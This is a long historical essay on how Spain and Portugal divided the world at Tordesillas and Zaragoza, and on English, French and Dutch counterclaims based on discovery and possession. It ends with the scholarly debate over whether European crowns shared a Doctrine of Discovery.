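The line at 48.5° west enters Brazil near Belém, by the mouth of the Amazon, and reaches the southern coast near Paranaguá. The line at 44.7° west enters near São Luís and reaches the southern coast near Paraty, between Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. The two lines are more than 400 kilometres apart near the equator. With either of the common lengths for the league, São Paulo, at 46.6° west, is in Portugal's half if the pilots measure from Santo Antão and in Castile's if they measure from Boa Vista. Ferrer's figure, measured from Boa Vista, puts Rio in Castile's half as well.

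Modern writers do not agree either. Levesque puts the line between 44° and 48° west, depending on the starting point, while *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)* puts it between 48° and 49°. Carlos Madrid, in *Treaty of Tordesillas*, reports that the Castilians argued for a Castilian league of 4.18 kilometres. At that length, 370 leagues would be only about 1,550 kilometres, or 14.5°, and the line would fall near 40° west even if measured from Santo Antão. A short league favoured Castile in America but favoured Portugal on the other side of the world, which was more valuable by the 1520s.

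### The Moluccas

The 1494 treaty gave Portugal what lay east of the line and Castile what lay west of it, but set no limit on how far either half extended. Because the earth is round, each crown could claim all of Asia under the treaty as long as it kept sailing in its own direction.

The problem became urgent when the Portuguese reached the Moluccas, the Spice Islands of what is now eastern Indonesia, in 1512. In 1514 Pope Leo X granted Portugal whatever it found on its voyages. Davenport (1917), in *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States*, reads this grant as covering even lands more than halfway round the earth, which would have settled the matter in Portugal's favour. But Davenport also observes that both governments went on to negotiate as if the line of 1494 continued round the globe and cut it in two. The treaty contains no such provision. Portugal argued mainly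 about where the halves met, even though its papal grant was more generous.

When the globe is divided in half, moving the Atlantic line one degree west gives Portugal one more degree of Brazil but one less degree of Asia. Portugal now had reason to want the Atlantic line farther east and Spain to want it farther west, the opposite of what they would have wanted if only Brazil had been at stake.

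Ferdinand Magellan was a Portuguese captain who had served in the East and thought that Manuel had treated him badly. He persuaded Charles of Spain, the grandson of Ferdinand and Isabella, that the Moluccas lay in the Spanish half. Charles assured Manuel that his commanders had orders to respect the line, but Manuel's agents tried to stop the voyage anyway. Magellan died on the way. His surviving ships reached the islands in November 1521, and local rulers made treaties with the Spaniards and declared themselves Charles's vassals. The Portuguese destroyed the trading post that the Spaniards were setting up and seized one of their ships. The *Victoria*, the only ship to complete the voyage round the world, stopped at the Cape Verde Islands on the way home, where the Portuguese detained several of her crew. John III, the new king of Portugal, sent four caravels after her but did not catch her.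 Her cargo was worth so much that Charles began fitting out another fleet before the end of 1522.

Charles and John then argued about who possessed the Moluccas. Charles maintained that seeing a place first was not enough, and that Portugal had never taken the islands, whereas their rulers acknowledged him. John's side replied that the Portuguese had found them, and that even if they lay in the Spanish half, the treaty required Spain to ask Portugal to surrender them. This clause was meant to make discovery unimportant, but it gave Portugal a reason to invoke discovery again, because the crown already in possession could wait for the other to prove where the line was.

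Charles suggested that Pope Adrian VI, his former tutor, send a ship and act as umpire, but nothing came of the idea. In the Treaty of Vitoria of February 1524, the two kings instead agreed to a conference on the frontier between Badajoz in Spain and Elvas in Portugal. Each would appoint three astrologers and three pilots to locate the line, and three lawyers to decide who was in possession. All would swear on the Gospels to set aside love, fear, hate and interest. They had until the end of May, and neither king was to send a trading fleet to the islands before then.

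They met on 11 April but reached no agreement. Neither team of lawyers would act as plaintiff, since the plaintiff in a case about possession more or less admits that the other party has it. The astronomers and pilots could not agree on the length of a degree. The Portuguese insisted on measuring the 370 leagues from the eastern Cape Verde Islands, although they would lose part of Brazil that way, and the Spaniards insisted on the western ones. This choice moved the line by less than three degrees, while the two sides' maps differed by 46° on the distance from the islands to the Moluccas. Each side placed the Moluccas inside its own half, the Portuguese by 21° and the Spaniards by even more. At the end of May the Spanish members voted to stop.

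Portugal was right that the Moluccas lay in its half, though by a much smaller margin than it thought. Ternate, one of the main clove islands, is at about 127° east. If the Atlantic line is at 47.4° west, its continuation on the far side of the globe is at 132.6° east, about five degrees east of Ternate. Every line in the table above puts the Moluccas in Portugal's half. For them to fall in Spain's, the Atlantic line would have to be at about 53° west, well west of any of these estimates.

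Portugal next proposed that the experts continue without a time limit, with neutral umpires to break a deadlock. The judges would go to confession, take communion together and swear over the consecrated host. Charles accepted the umpires and the oath, but he would not promise to keep his ships at home in the meantime. His next fleet had already sailed in July 1525, before he had answered the Portuguese ambassador's representations. Charles explained that he had been very busy and had forgotten.

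### The sale at Zaragoza

Charles was by then Holy Roman Emperor as well as king of Spain, and his wars in Europe had left him short of money. Early in 1527 he thought of selling or pawning his claim to the islands to Portugal. At about the same time he tried to interest Henry VIII of England in buying them. John of Portugal was interested, but he worried whether Charles could legally sell, because Charles had promised the Cortes, the parliament of Castile, never to give them up. Lawyers of Charles's own royal council decided that he did not need the Cortes's consent.

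Under the Treaty of Zaragoza of 22 April 1529, Portugal paid Charles 350,000 ducats, about 1.2 tonnes of gold, for all his rights in the Moluccas and the lands and seas around them, up to a new line east of the islands. Princeton University Library's *Lines of Demarcation* puts this line almost three hundred leagues, or 17°, east of the Moluccas. Those two figures agree if a degree has 17½ leagues, but the experts at Badajoz had failed to agree on how many leagues a degree has. The new line had the advantage of being measured from the disputed islands. Both crowns knew how to sail there, and they no longer needed to know how far the islands were from Brazil.

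The contract was closer to a pawn than a sale, since Charles or his successors could cancel it at any time by repaying the full price. The crowns also kept the scientific question open. A draft from five days earlier, most of which survived into the final treaty, provided for experts to go on examining the claims. If the experts found for Portugal, Charles would have four years to return the money. If he broke the agreement, the sale would become unconditional. This was a better penalty than excommunication because Portugal already held the islands and Charles stood to lose only his option to buy them back.

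Charles V never bought the islands back, although the Cortes asked in 1548 that the realm be allowed to redeem them, even if only to have the spice trade for six years. Portugal had paid a large sum for islands that were probably already its own under the treaty of 1494. It may still have been a good bargain, because Portugal could not prove this and Spain kept sending fleets. Princeton University Library calculates that the two lines gave Portugal about 191° of the globe and Spain about 169°, give or take four degrees. Neither side at Zaragoza seems to have insisted on equal halves once Portugal was paying for the islands.

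### How well they kept the bargain

Carlos Madrid counts the Treaty of Tordesillas as in effect for almost three hundred years, leaving out 1580 to 1640, when the two crowns had the same king. That count is generous, but the treaty did hold in some cases where keeping it was against a crown's interest. The best example is Brazil. Vicente Yáñez Pinzón, a Castilian captain, landed there almost three months before Cabral and formally took possession for Castile, and another Castilian, Diego de Lepe, followed him. Castile had the better claim by discovery, but it let Portugal settle the coast because it was on Portugal's side of the line. A few years later, a Portuguese protest was enough to make Castile postpone another Pinzón expedition, which was to look for a western passage to the Spice Islands.

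The crowns did not act this way out of friendship. Davenport describes a 1536 treaty in which Portugal, hoping to spare its own ships, let French privateers attack Spanish treasure fleets from its harbours. In 1552, when the French were robbing both countries, Spain and Portugal agreed to protect their Indies fleets.

Portugal and Castile had better reasons than their oaths for keeping to the line. They shared a long land border, so each could retaliate at home for an injury in the Indies. Their royal families also kept intermarrying, and in the 1520s John III and Charles V married each other's sisters. Probably more important, the line gave each crown what it already cared about most. Portugal was busy in Africa and India, and Castile in the Caribbean and then in Mexico and Peru, so for decades neither gave up much by staying on its own side. The exception was the Moluccas, which were extremely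 profitable, and no one could determine which side of the line they were on. The two kingdoms seized ships and took prisoners there, and they kept fighting until Portugal paid Castile to stop.

Each crown also broke the bargain when it could get away with it. The Philippines lie west of the Moluccas, so they were well inside the area that Charles had sold in 1529. A Spanish expedition still went there in 1542, and the Portuguese governor of the Moluccas demanded that it leave. In the 1560s Miguel López de Legazpi founded a permanent Spanish colony. He told the inhabitants that they belonged to his king and lay within the king's demarcation, so the king wanted only their recognition as lord. The Treaty of Zaragoza placed them about twenty degrees outside it. Portugal protested in 1568 without result, and the union of the crowns in 1580 quieted the dispute.

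The Portuguese did much the same in South America. Settlers, slave raiders and missionaries pushed far up the Amazon and into the interior, especially while Spain and Portugal shared a king and the line seemed to matter less. In 1680 the Portuguese founded Colônia do Sacramento on the River Plate, across the water from Buenos Aires. It is at nearly 58° west, about nine degrees beyond the most westerly line in the table. The Spaniards captured it within months and returned it the next year under a provisional treaty, but they and the Portuguese fought over it again in the following century.

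By then each crown had a treaty claim against the other. Spain could cite the Treaty of Tordesillas against the Portuguese in Brazil, and Portugal cited the Treaty of Zaragoza against the Spaniards in the Philippines, claiming either the land or something of equal value. The two crowns cancelled both claims in the Treaty of Madrid of 13 January 1750, which annulled Alexander's line and the lines of 1494 and 1529. Spain kept the Philippines, and Portugal gave up any right to recover its 350,000 ducats.

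The negotiators of the 1750 Treaty of Madrid based the border on actual possession instead of the earlier lines. Giannattasio, in *Treaty of Madrid of 1750 and Court society*, notes that accounts of the treaty usually stress the skill of Alexandre de Gusmão, a Brazilian-born diplomat, in winning favourable terms for Portugal with the principle of *uti possidetis*. Under this principle, Latin for "as you possess", each party keeps what it occupies. The first Portuguese draft, of September 1748, called for preserving current possession wherever this caused no serious inconvenience. Where they could, the negotiators used rivers and mountain ridges as boundaries, which surveyors could find more easily than a line of longitude.

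The crowns still traded land where possession was inconvenient. Portugal gave up Colônia, a centre of smuggling, and free navigation of the River Plate in exchange for two areas on the border of Brazil. One of these contained seven Jesuit missions, which the crowns agreed to move. According to the encyclopedia entry *Madrid, Treaty of (1750)*, that meant moving thirty thousand Guaraní. They already lived on the land, but the rule of 1750 counted only possession by the two crowns. Many of the Guaraní refused to leave, and in 1756 a joint Spanish and Portuguese army defeated them. The crowns annulled the treaty in 1761, partly because of the trouble it had caused, and fixed a similar boundary at San Ildefonso in 1777.

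## English, French and Dutch claims by discovery and possession

The kings of England and France had not signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, so they did not think it bound them. Some of them also denied that a pope could give away land he did not own. If they were right on both points, a crown could gain title overseas only through discovery or effective possession by its own people. Latecomers had reason to insist on possession, because Spaniards had sailed along long stretches of coast that they had not settled.

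### Catholic kings outside the bargain

This objection is older than Protestantism. On 5 March 1496, less than two years after Tordesillas, the Catholic Henry VII of England issued letters patent, an open letter conferring a right, to John Cabot, a Venetian citizen, and his three sons. They could take five ships, at their own expense, to any coast of the "eastern, western and northern sea", according to the text in the University of Bristol's *The Smugglers' City*. Henry left out the south, where Columbus's islands and Portuguese Guinea lay. He evidently expected Cabot to find inhabited land. Cabot was to look for lands of the heathen that "before this time have been unknown to all Christians", and he could raise the king's banner in every village, town and castle he found there, as The National Archives' *John Cabot* shows.

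Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *1496 cabot patent* takes the words about Christians to mean that Cabot could not intrude on Spanish and Portuguese discoveries. That seems right, and it was a real concession, since it barred him even from places that Spaniards had seen but never settled. But Henry did not accept the line in the Atlantic beyond which Alexander VI had given Castile everything, including lands nobody had found yet. Ferdinand and Isabella told their ambassador in London that such a voyage would injure both them and Portugal, but Henry let Cabot sail anyway.

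In August 1497 Lorenzo Pasqualigo, a Venetian in London, wrote home that Cabot had found a mainland 700 leagues away. Cabot had put up a large cross with the flags of England and Venice, according to the letter, which Fordham University reproduces. He had met nobody, but he brought back game snares and a needle for making nets, so he knew that people lived there when he claimed the land for Henry.

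Francis I of France made the best-known protest against the division of the world, supposedly by asking to see the clause in Adam's will that left him out. The story is usually based on a letter of 27 January 1541 from the Cardinal of Toledo to Charles V. According to the cardinal, Francis had told a Spanish envoy that the sun warmed him as well as others, and that he would like to see Adam's will to learn how Adam had divided the world. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who had fought under Cortés in Mexico, told a similar story but placed it in the 1520s, after French privateers had captured some of the Mexican treasure. He wrote decades later and had been across the Atlantic at the time. The cardinal's letter is much better evidence, though it is still a Spaniard's second-hand report of an unwelcome remark. Francis probably said something of the kind, but the exact words usually quoted are unreliable.

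His plainer arguments mattered more. In the same exchanges he reportedly maintained that popes had spiritual authority but could not distribute land among kings, and that seeing a coast from a passing ship did not give possession of it. By the usual account, he had earlier sought a pope's help, persuading Clement VII in 1533 that Alexander's bull applied only to lands already known, not to those that other crowns found later. This is hard to reconcile with the bull, in which Alexander granted lands "found and to be found". Clement may have agreed partly because a young relative of his was about to marry Francis's son.

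On 15 January 1541, Francis commissioned the Sieur de Roberval to colonise Canada, but excluded any land that allied princes held or ruled. Cavanagh (2016), in *Companies, Private International Law, and Diplomacy in the Atlantic World*, quotes the clause, in which Francis singled out his "very dear and beloved" brother, the king of Portugal. Francis therefore rejected the division of the world but, on paper, respected his allies' claims to land they actually held.

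### Elizabeth's answer to Mendoza

Francis Drake came home in 1580 from a voyage round the world with a huge quantity of Spanish treasure. Elizabeth I's commission had given him power over his own crew and little else. The Spanish ambassador, Bernardino de Mendoza, demanded the treasure back and relied on the pope's grant to argue that the English had no right to be in the Indies.

The famous reply comes from Camden's history of the reign, *Annales Rerum Gestarum Angliae et Hiberniae Regnante Elizabetha*, which first appeared in 1615. Writers often treat it as Elizabeth's own speech, but Cavanagh follows the historian Richard Tuck in crediting it to Robert Beale, one of her diplomats. Mendoza's letters also give reason for some caution about the scene. In a dispatch of 16 October 1580, available on British History Online, he complained to Philip II that the queen had not yet received him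 and her council had not replied. He suspected that they wanted time to hide some of the plunder. Camden's text, written up 35 years later, is best read as a good statement of the English case rather than a transcript.

Beale first complained that Spain had shut the English out of trade, contrary to the law of nations, and had helped rebels in Ireland and England, which had cost Elizabeth more than Drake took. On title, he argued that Elizabeth owed the pope no obedience, so the pope could neither bind her nor make the king of Spain his vassal for the New World. Apart from the pope's gift, he said, the Spaniards could point only to having landed here and there, built a few huts and named some rivers and capes, which did not make them owners. He concluded that other princes could trade in the Indies and found colonies "where the Spanish do not inhabit", in Cavanagh's translation, and that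 anyone could sail the ocean.

The key clause in the argument was "prescription without possession avails nothing". In Roman law, prescription meant becoming the owner of something by possessing it long enough, usually thirty or forty years without interruption for land. Patricia Seed, a historian of colonial ceremonies, took "prescription" to mean a declaration or decree, and so read the clause as a rule of English law that no other European power shared. Cavanagh objects that Beale was using the Roman term, which a Spanish diplomat would have known. Cavanagh's reading is better because it gives Beale a sensible reply to the obvious Spanish argument that Spain had claimed the Indies for almost ninety years. Beale could answer that those years did not count in places where no Spaniard had been living.

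Beale could have gone further by quoting the Spaniard Fernando Vázquez de Menchaca, who had argued in 1564 that prescription was part of a state's internal law and could not apply between foreigners. Vázquez also called it insane to claim that long use gave Spain or Portugal a right to keep others off the ocean.

Beale also called the pope's grant a "donation of things belonging to somebody else", without saying to whom they belonged. If he meant the inhabitants, his objection applied equally to an English colony. Yet within a sentence he claimed a right to found one wherever there were no Spaniards, without mentioning the inhabitants.

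The English argument that Philip gained no title by building huts and naming capes also counted against Elizabeth's claim to California. Drake landed there in 1579. UC Davis' *Description of Noua Albion [California]* reproduces an account in which the lord of the country offered him dominion over it, and he took possession for the queen and named it Nova Albion. His party also nailed a brass plate to a post, with Elizabeth's name on it and a sixpence to show her portrait. The two sides had no common language, so the English were at best guessing from gestures that they had been offered dominion. Drake left after a few weeks and no colony followed.

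### What the English charters kept from the bull

Elizabeth had already put the rule about possession into a patent for Sir Humphrey Gilbert in 1578, and she used it again for his half-brother Sir Walter Raleigh in 1584. James I repeated it when he chartered the Virginia Company in 1606. The table shows which land each grant excluded because another European power had a claim to it.

| Grant | Land the recipient could not take |
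|---|---|
| Alexander VI to Castile, 4 May 1493 | Places that a Christian king or prince actually possessed by Christmas 1492 |
| Henry VII to Cabot, 1496 | Places that any Christians already knew about |
| Francis I to Roberval, 1541 | Places that allied princes held or ruled |
| Elizabeth I to Gilbert, 1578 | Places that a Christian prince or people actually possessed |
| Elizabeth I to Raleigh, 1584 | Places that a Christian prince actually possessed or Christian people inhabited |
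| James I to the Virginia Company, 1606 | Places that a Christian prince or people actually possessed at that date |

Between 1496 and 1578 the English stopped respecting Spanish claims based only on discovery. This brought them closer to the rule of Pope Alexander VI, which had also protected only lands in actual possession. But Alexander judged possession as of Christmas 1492, while Elizabeth and James judged it as of the date of their own grants. Spain could therefore keep what it had settled in the meantime, and the rest was open to English claims.

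After the break with Rome, English grants still made an exception only for lands possessed by Christians. The people of Virginia possessed their villages and fields in 1606, but James's exception did not cover them, just as Alexander's had not covered the islanders. Alexander claimed authority from God to dispose of such places. Elizabeth denied that the pope had this authority, but she granted Gilbert the lands of the heathen to hold for ever without explaining how they had become hers to grant. She acted of her "meere motion", an old chancery formula meaning of her own accord, and Alexander had similarly declared that nobody had asked him to make his grant.

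Other parts of the bull have close counterparts in the English grants. Alexander excommunicated merchants who went to Castile's islands without a licence, and Elizabeth let Gilbert seize ships that traded in his harbours without one, unless storms had driven them in. She also barred anyone else from settling within two hundred leagues of any colony Gilbert founded in the next six years. Alexander ordered that the inhabitants be converted, and James hoped that the Virginia colonists would spread Christianity to people living in "Darkness and miserable Ignorance".

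Gilbert's patent had a clause with no equivalent in the bull. If his men robbed the subjects of a friendly prince and did not make good the loss, Elizabeth would put them outside her protection, and any prince could then pursue them as enemies. She was willing to have colonies in America but did not want to be drawn into their quarrels. Gilbert claimed St John's harbour in Newfoundland in 1583 but drowned on the way home without having founded a colony. By 1590 Raleigh's settlers at Roanoke, in what is now North Carolina, had disappeared.

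James's charter of 1606 also had to keep two groups of English claimants apart. It covered the coast from 34° to 45° north. London merchants could settle in the southern part and Plymouth merchants in the northern part, but their areas overlapped by three degrees. Whichever group settled in the overlap second had to stay at least a hundred miles from the other. Each group's first settlement also entitled it to fifty miles of coast in each direction and a hundred miles inland. James was in effect setting how much land a few houses could secure, which Beale had not addressed when he mocked Spanish huts.

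### Hakluyt and the return of discovery

Richard Hakluyt, a clergyman who collected accounts of voyages, wrote his *Discourse of Western Planting* in 1584 to win Elizabeth's support for Raleigh. He argued that her title to America from Florida to the Arctic was "more lawfull and righte then the Spaniardes or any other Christian Princes" (quoted in Tomlins, 2007). Like Beale, he denied that the pope could give kingdoms away, and he pointed out that Alexander was a Spaniard.

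But Hakluyt needed more than a refutation of the bull, because in 1584 England had no colony between Florida and the Arctic. So he went back to discovery, pointing out that Cabot had reached the American mainland in 1497, the year before Columbus did. He also cited Madoc, a Welsh prince said to have crossed the Atlantic in the twelfth century. John Dee, a mathematician and geographer who advised Elizabeth, had gone back further in his *Limits of the British Empire* (1577–8), crediting King Arthur with sixth-century conquests in the North Atlantic. Tomlins suggests taking Dee's history seriously as something an expert could then present as known. That is a fair way to understand Dee, but it does not make the legal argument valid, because if Spain gained no title from ninety years of prescription without possession, Arthur's heirs should not have gained one from a thousand.

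The English never quite chose between discovery and possession as the test of a claim. An unsigned paper of about 1613, summarised in British History Online's *America and West Indies*, combined them in the phrase "discovery and actual possession". The writer applied the possession test strictly to Spain, listing the countries and islands it actually held and noting that its towns in the Strait of Magellan were in ruins and that it had only two small ones in Florida. He was more generous to England, which he said owned the whole east coast from 32° to 72° north, more than 4,000 kilometres in a straight line. He reasoned that Raleigh's men had taken possession of it and that the English had planted two colonies, though one had vanished and the other was a small settlement on the James River. He also counted Nova Albion as English, and argued that the Spaniards already had more land than they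 could manage.

### Grotius and the owners of the Indies

Hugo Grotius gave the fullest answer to title by discovery, in *Mare Liberum* ("The Free Sea") of 1609. In 1603 a captain of what had become the Dutch East India Company had captured the *Santa Catarina*, a rich Portuguese ship, near Singapore, and Grotius wrote a long defence of the seizure for the company. *Mare Liberum* is a reworking of the twelfth chapter of that defence (Cavanagh 2016, *Prescription and Empire from Justinian to Grotius*). Historians learned this only after the manuscript of the full defence was found in 1864. Grotius had to show that Portugal had no right to keep the Dutch out of the East Indies.

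Claims by discovery were based partly on the Roman rule that a thing without an owner belongs to the first person to take it. The Roman jurists' examples were mostly wild animals, birds, fish and swarms of bees, along with gems on the seashore and, rarely, an island that rises out of the sea. Land in their texts usually already has an owner. Modern writers often apply the Latin term *terra nullius*, meaning ownerless land, to these claims, but Tomlins points out that it appears nowhere in the Roman texts and dates from much later.

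Grotius made two arguments against the Portuguese claim under this rule. First, he argued that finding something, in the legal sense, means taking hold of it and not just seeing it. The Portuguese held a few forts in the Indies, but elsewhere they paid tolls to local rulers and asked permission to trade, which owners would not need to do. Second, even taking hold of a thing gives no title if it already has an owner. Java, Ceylon and the Moluccas had always had their own kings and laws. Some of their people were Muslims and others worshipped idols, but he held that unbelief did not cancel public or private ownership, and that taking their land because they were not Christians was robbery. He relied here on Vitoria and other Spanish theologians, which made the argument awkward for Philip III, who ruled both Spain and Portugal.

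He argued that Pope Alexander's ruling bound only Spain and Portugal if it was meant to settle a dispute between them. If Alexander had meant to give them the Indies, he had no power to do so, since Christ's dominion, as Vitoria had held, was spiritual.

This is a much better argument than Beale's, because Grotius recognized that land without Portuguese still belonged to the Javanese, whereas Beale treated land without Spaniards as open to the English. But Javanese ownership also suited the Dutch very well, since they wanted to buy spices and an owner can choose his customers.

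The Dutch were less attached to free trade once they had their own position to defend. The Dutch East India Company made local rulers promise to sell their spices to it alone. When English merchants complained, Grotius went to London in 1613 as one of the Dutch negotiators, and the English quoted his *Mare Liberum* to him. He replied that the rulers had bound themselves by contract. Such contracts were consistent with treating the rulers as owners, but they restricted trade. In 1621 the company conquered the Banda Islands, whose people had been selling nutmeg to others, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of them.

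The Dutch openly relied on discovery in America. In March 1614 the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch Republic, promised anyone who found new harbours or countries a monopoly of the first four voyages there. That October it gave a group of merchants the sole Dutch right to trade between 40° and 45° north, after they produced a map of the coast. This whole stretch lay inside the area James had granted in 1606. A trade monopoly is a more modest claim than ownership, and the Dutch later bought land there from Native peoples.

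Grotius was more favorable to settlers in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). He wrote that if a people left part of its territory uncultivated, foreigners could settle there and make the land theirs, though the people's ruler would keep jurisdiction over it. This gave settlers dominium in the sense of ownership but not in the sense of jurisdiction.

### Crosses, turf, forts and maps

Under Roman law, taking possession of land required both intending to hold it as one's own and being physically present on it. A cross or a coat of arms was good evidence of intention but poor evidence of presence once the ship had left. In July 1534 Jacques Cartier put up a thirty-foot cross at Gaspé, in what is now Quebec, with an inscription wishing the king of France long life. Donnacona, an Iroquoian leader, came out in a canoe, pointed at the cross and then at the surrounding land, and made a long speech.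 Cartier understood him to mean that the country was his and that the French should have asked his permission. The French told him by signs that the cross was only a landmark for finding the harbour again. Apparently they wanted other Europeans, but not Donnacona, to recognise it as a claim.

Gilbert claimed Newfoundland at St John's using an English custom for transferring land. He had his men bring him a rod and a piece of turf, and put up the queen's arms in lead on a post. Medieval landowners had transferred land by handing the new owner a clump of earth or a twig, a practice that, as Cavanagh describes, gradually gave way to written deeds. No old owner was present at St John's, so Gilbert's own crew handed him the turf, in front of Spanish, Portuguese and French fishermen who had been using the harbour for years.

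Seed argues that each nation had its own idea of what created a right to land, drawn from its own law and everyday habits, and could make little sense of the others' ideas. To claim land, the English built houses and fences and planted gardens. The French held processions and looked for signs that the inhabitants agreed. The Portuguese measured latitudes, the Dutch drew maps, and the Spaniards read out a document.

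MacMillan, in *Sovereignty and Possession in the English New World*, disagrees. He separates two audiences for English claims, the native peoples and the rival crowns, and concentrates on the rivals. English common law had little force outside England, so the crown turned to Roman law, which civil lawyers across Europe had studied. It wanted to state its claims in terms a Spanish or French lawyer could understand. As Tomlins explains, MacMillan also argues that colonists had European ships in mind at least as much as the local inhabitants when they chose and fortified their sites. They had reason to fear other Europeans, since Spanish soldiers had seized a French fort in Florida in 1565 and killed most of the men they captured.

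Maps were more awkward evidence. A map with English names and royal arms could support a claim only if foreigners saw it, but an accurate one would also show them the harbours. MacMillan found that English manuscript maps were better than the printed ones, and attributes this to censors and mapmakers who wanted to advertise possession without giving away the details.

MacMillan has the better case on the arguments between crowns. Beale's reply to Mendoza makes most sense in terms of Roman law, and the exceptions in the bull and the later charters are too similar to have developed separately. Several nations also used crosses and royal arms. Seed is more convincing about what people did once they were ashore. Gilbert, for example, asked for a piece of turf, which Roman law did not require.

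Cavanagh thinks that MacMillan expects too much of the charters. A medieval king's patent was addressed to his own subjects and created no duties for anyone else's, and Cavanagh sees no sign that colonial patents were different. On this view, Elizabeth excluded lands possessed by Christians from Gilbert's patent to stop him from starting a war, not to make a legal case to Philip. A few documents were bolder. In 1612 Samuel de Champlain received a commission to arrest Frenchmen and "others" who traded on the St Lawrence without permission, and to send them to Normandy for trial. It included a request that foreign princes and their admirals respect this power. According to Cavanagh, the French never used it.

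## Whether European crowns shared a rule of discovery

By 1600, Spanish, French and English envoys had all argued about who found a coast first, who was living on it and whether seeing it was enough to claim it. Scholars disagree about what this proves. At the least, the crowns had a common vocabulary, since a Spanish lawyer knew what an Englishman meant by possession and could answer him. They may also have accepted a common rule about who got what, but this needs more evidence, because envoys could cite the same rule for years without intending to give up anything because of it. The rule may even have prevented wars between the crowns, which needs more evidence still.

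The best evidence of a rule would be a case in which a crown wanted some land and could have taken it, but left it alone because a rival had discovered it. Castile held back in Brazil, but it had promised to do so at Tordesillas. The harder cases involve crowns that had made no such promise.

### Miller's international law of colonialism

Robert J. Miller, a law professor at Arizona State University and a citizen of the Eastern Shawnee Tribe, has made the best-known case for a rule. He calls it the Doctrine of Discovery and counts it among the earliest parts of international law. Miller (2026), in *The International Law of Colonialism*, breaks it into ten elements, all of which he draws from an 1823 decision of the United States Supreme Court. Most of them, such as Christianity, civilization and conquest, are about the inhabitants. Four would also regulate the claimants against each other:

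- **First discovery** gave a claim to the first European country to find a place, but only an incomplete and temporary one.
- **Actual occupancy** turned this into full title if the country built a fort, trading post or settlement within a reasonable time.
- **Preemption** gave the discoverer the sole right to buy land from the inhabitants, which shut out other European buyers.
- **Contiguity** settled how much land came with a discovery. A country that found the mouth of a river could claim everything the river drained.

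Miller (2019) adds in *The Doctrine of Discovery* that two countries with neighbouring settlements would each get the empty land up to the halfway point between them.

This would be a usable rule. If a Portuguese captain sighted an island and a Castilian built a fort there months later, Portugal would have the better claim at first, but would lose it if it sent nobody to settle within a reasonable time. Lawyers call such a claim an inchoate title, an incomplete right that lapses unless effective possession follows.

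Miller's best evidence is that explorers buried objects to use as proof in future disputes. Captain Cook buried English coins in bottles in Alaska, the Spanish did the same, and the Russians buried numbered metal plates. They would hardly have bothered if they thought no other European would care. The plates show that the Russians expected a dispute, but we can't tell from them whether anyone would have given way.

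The main weakness of Miller's case is that he leaves out the history that should settle the point in dispute, whether the Christian countries came to an understanding. He writes that England, France and Holland contested the Iberian claims and fought against them, but that he will not cover this long history. He then concludes that the Christian countries did come to an understanding "through collective greed, and international law".

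Miller has also given different dates for the start of the rule about occupancy. In 2019 he credited it to England in the 1570s, and in 2026 to Elizabeth I in the 1550s, although she became queen only in November 1558. The idea itself is older than either date. Alexander VI used actual possession to cancel other princes' grants in 1493, and Francis I argued for it in 1541. Miller also says that Elizabeth and James I sent settlers to lands "unknown to all Christians", but that was Henry VII's wording in 1496. Elizabeth excluded only places that Christians actually possessed, so if there was a rule, England's version of it had changed.

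### The case against a shared rule

In *The Doctrine of Discovery Reconsidered*, a review of a book by Miller and three co-authors, the Canadian legal scholar Kent McNeil (2016) doubted that a rule of discovery had ever been part of the European law of nations. Spain and Portugal favoured discovery and papal grants because these generally suited them, while France and Britain relied more on symbolic acts, charters and occupation.

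His argument depends on how custom becomes law without a treaty: states must regularly follow a practice because they think they are obliged to. McNeil (1999), in *Sovereignty and the Aboriginal Nations of Rupert's Land*, found no such practice. All the colonising powers used voyages of discovery and symbolic acts to support their own claims, and they tended to ridicule similar claims by their rivals. Slattery (1991), in *Aboriginal Sovereignty and Imperial Claims*, likewise doubted that the supposed rules were mutually accepted even among the nations that stood to gain from them.

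McNeil's own example is Rupert's Land, the country around Hudson Bay. Charles II granted it to the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670, and most people have taken the grant to cover everything that drains into the bay. England's claim then rested on a few voyages between 1610 and 1631 and a single trading post, built in 1668. If contiguity had been law, the whole basin would have been English. But in 1884 the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal in the British Empire, put the southern boundary of the company's territory at the Winnipeg River, well inside the basin. The Lord Chancellor said during the argument that the company had a right to the rest "if they were able to make themselves masters of the country", but that another nation had come in first. That nation was France, which had built fur-trading posts there in the eighteenth century.

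The charge of hypocrisy is weaker evidence against a shared rule than McNeil and Slattery suggest. Parties to lawsuits argue for a strict reading of a rule one year and a loose reading the next, and this doesn't show that the rule doesn't exist. But a judge applies the rule to the party that dislikes it, and the crowns had no judge after they stopped deferring to the pope. The only way to tell whether a crown accepted the rule is therefore to look at what it did when the rule went against it.

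Benton and Straumann's *Acquiring Empire by Law* (2010), a study of how Europeans used the Roman law of *res nullius*, things without an owner, offers a better explanation of the hypocrisy. The clear definitions come mainly from critics of empire, such as Vitoria and Grotius. Empire builders borrowed from Roman law unsystematically and relied on what Benton and Straumann call a "congeries of strategies", a jumble of arguments for asserting and defending claims. A claimant might plead discovery, occupation and a papal grant together, even if they were inconsistent, because he could not know which would work. Benton and Straumann also note that most modern scholars deny that papal grants could create binding international law, though the grants strengthened a claimant's position in negotiations.

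This account explains why the arguments sound so alike without assuming that anyone felt bound by them. Lind (2020), in *Doctrines of Discovery*, also questions whether a single doctrine prevailed for centuries.

### Fort Caroline

The rival French and Spanish claims in Florida were a test of the supposed rule. Juan Ponce de León landed there for Spain in 1513, and later Spanish captains took formal possession, but several attempts to found a colony failed, the last in 1561. In 1562 Jean Ribault, a French Protestant captain, put up stone columns with the French royal arms on the coasts of what are now Florida and South Carolina. In 1564 René de Laudonnière built Fort Caroline near present-day Jacksonville.

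Spain's claim rested on discovery and France's on actual occupancy. Under Miller's rule France should have won, because 51 years without a lasting settlement is surely more than a reasonable time. Philip II did not accept France's claim. In 1564 an expedition from Cuba found one of Ribault's columns and took it to Havana. In September 1565 Pedro Menéndez de Avilés founded St Augustine, marched overland to Fort Caroline and took it at dawn, killing about 130 men. Over the next few weeks he killed more than two hundred others, including Ribault, who had surrendered after storms wrecked their ships.

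The argument that followed strongly supports Benton and Straumann. The Spaniards cited the pope's grant and their own early voyages. Catherine de' Medici, the French king's mother, could have repeated Francis I's argument about possession, and her case would have been much better than his because Frenchmen had been living in the fort. But she too appealed to discovery, claiming that the coast was the "land of the Bretons" and that French sailors had found it about a century earlier, which would have been before Columbus.

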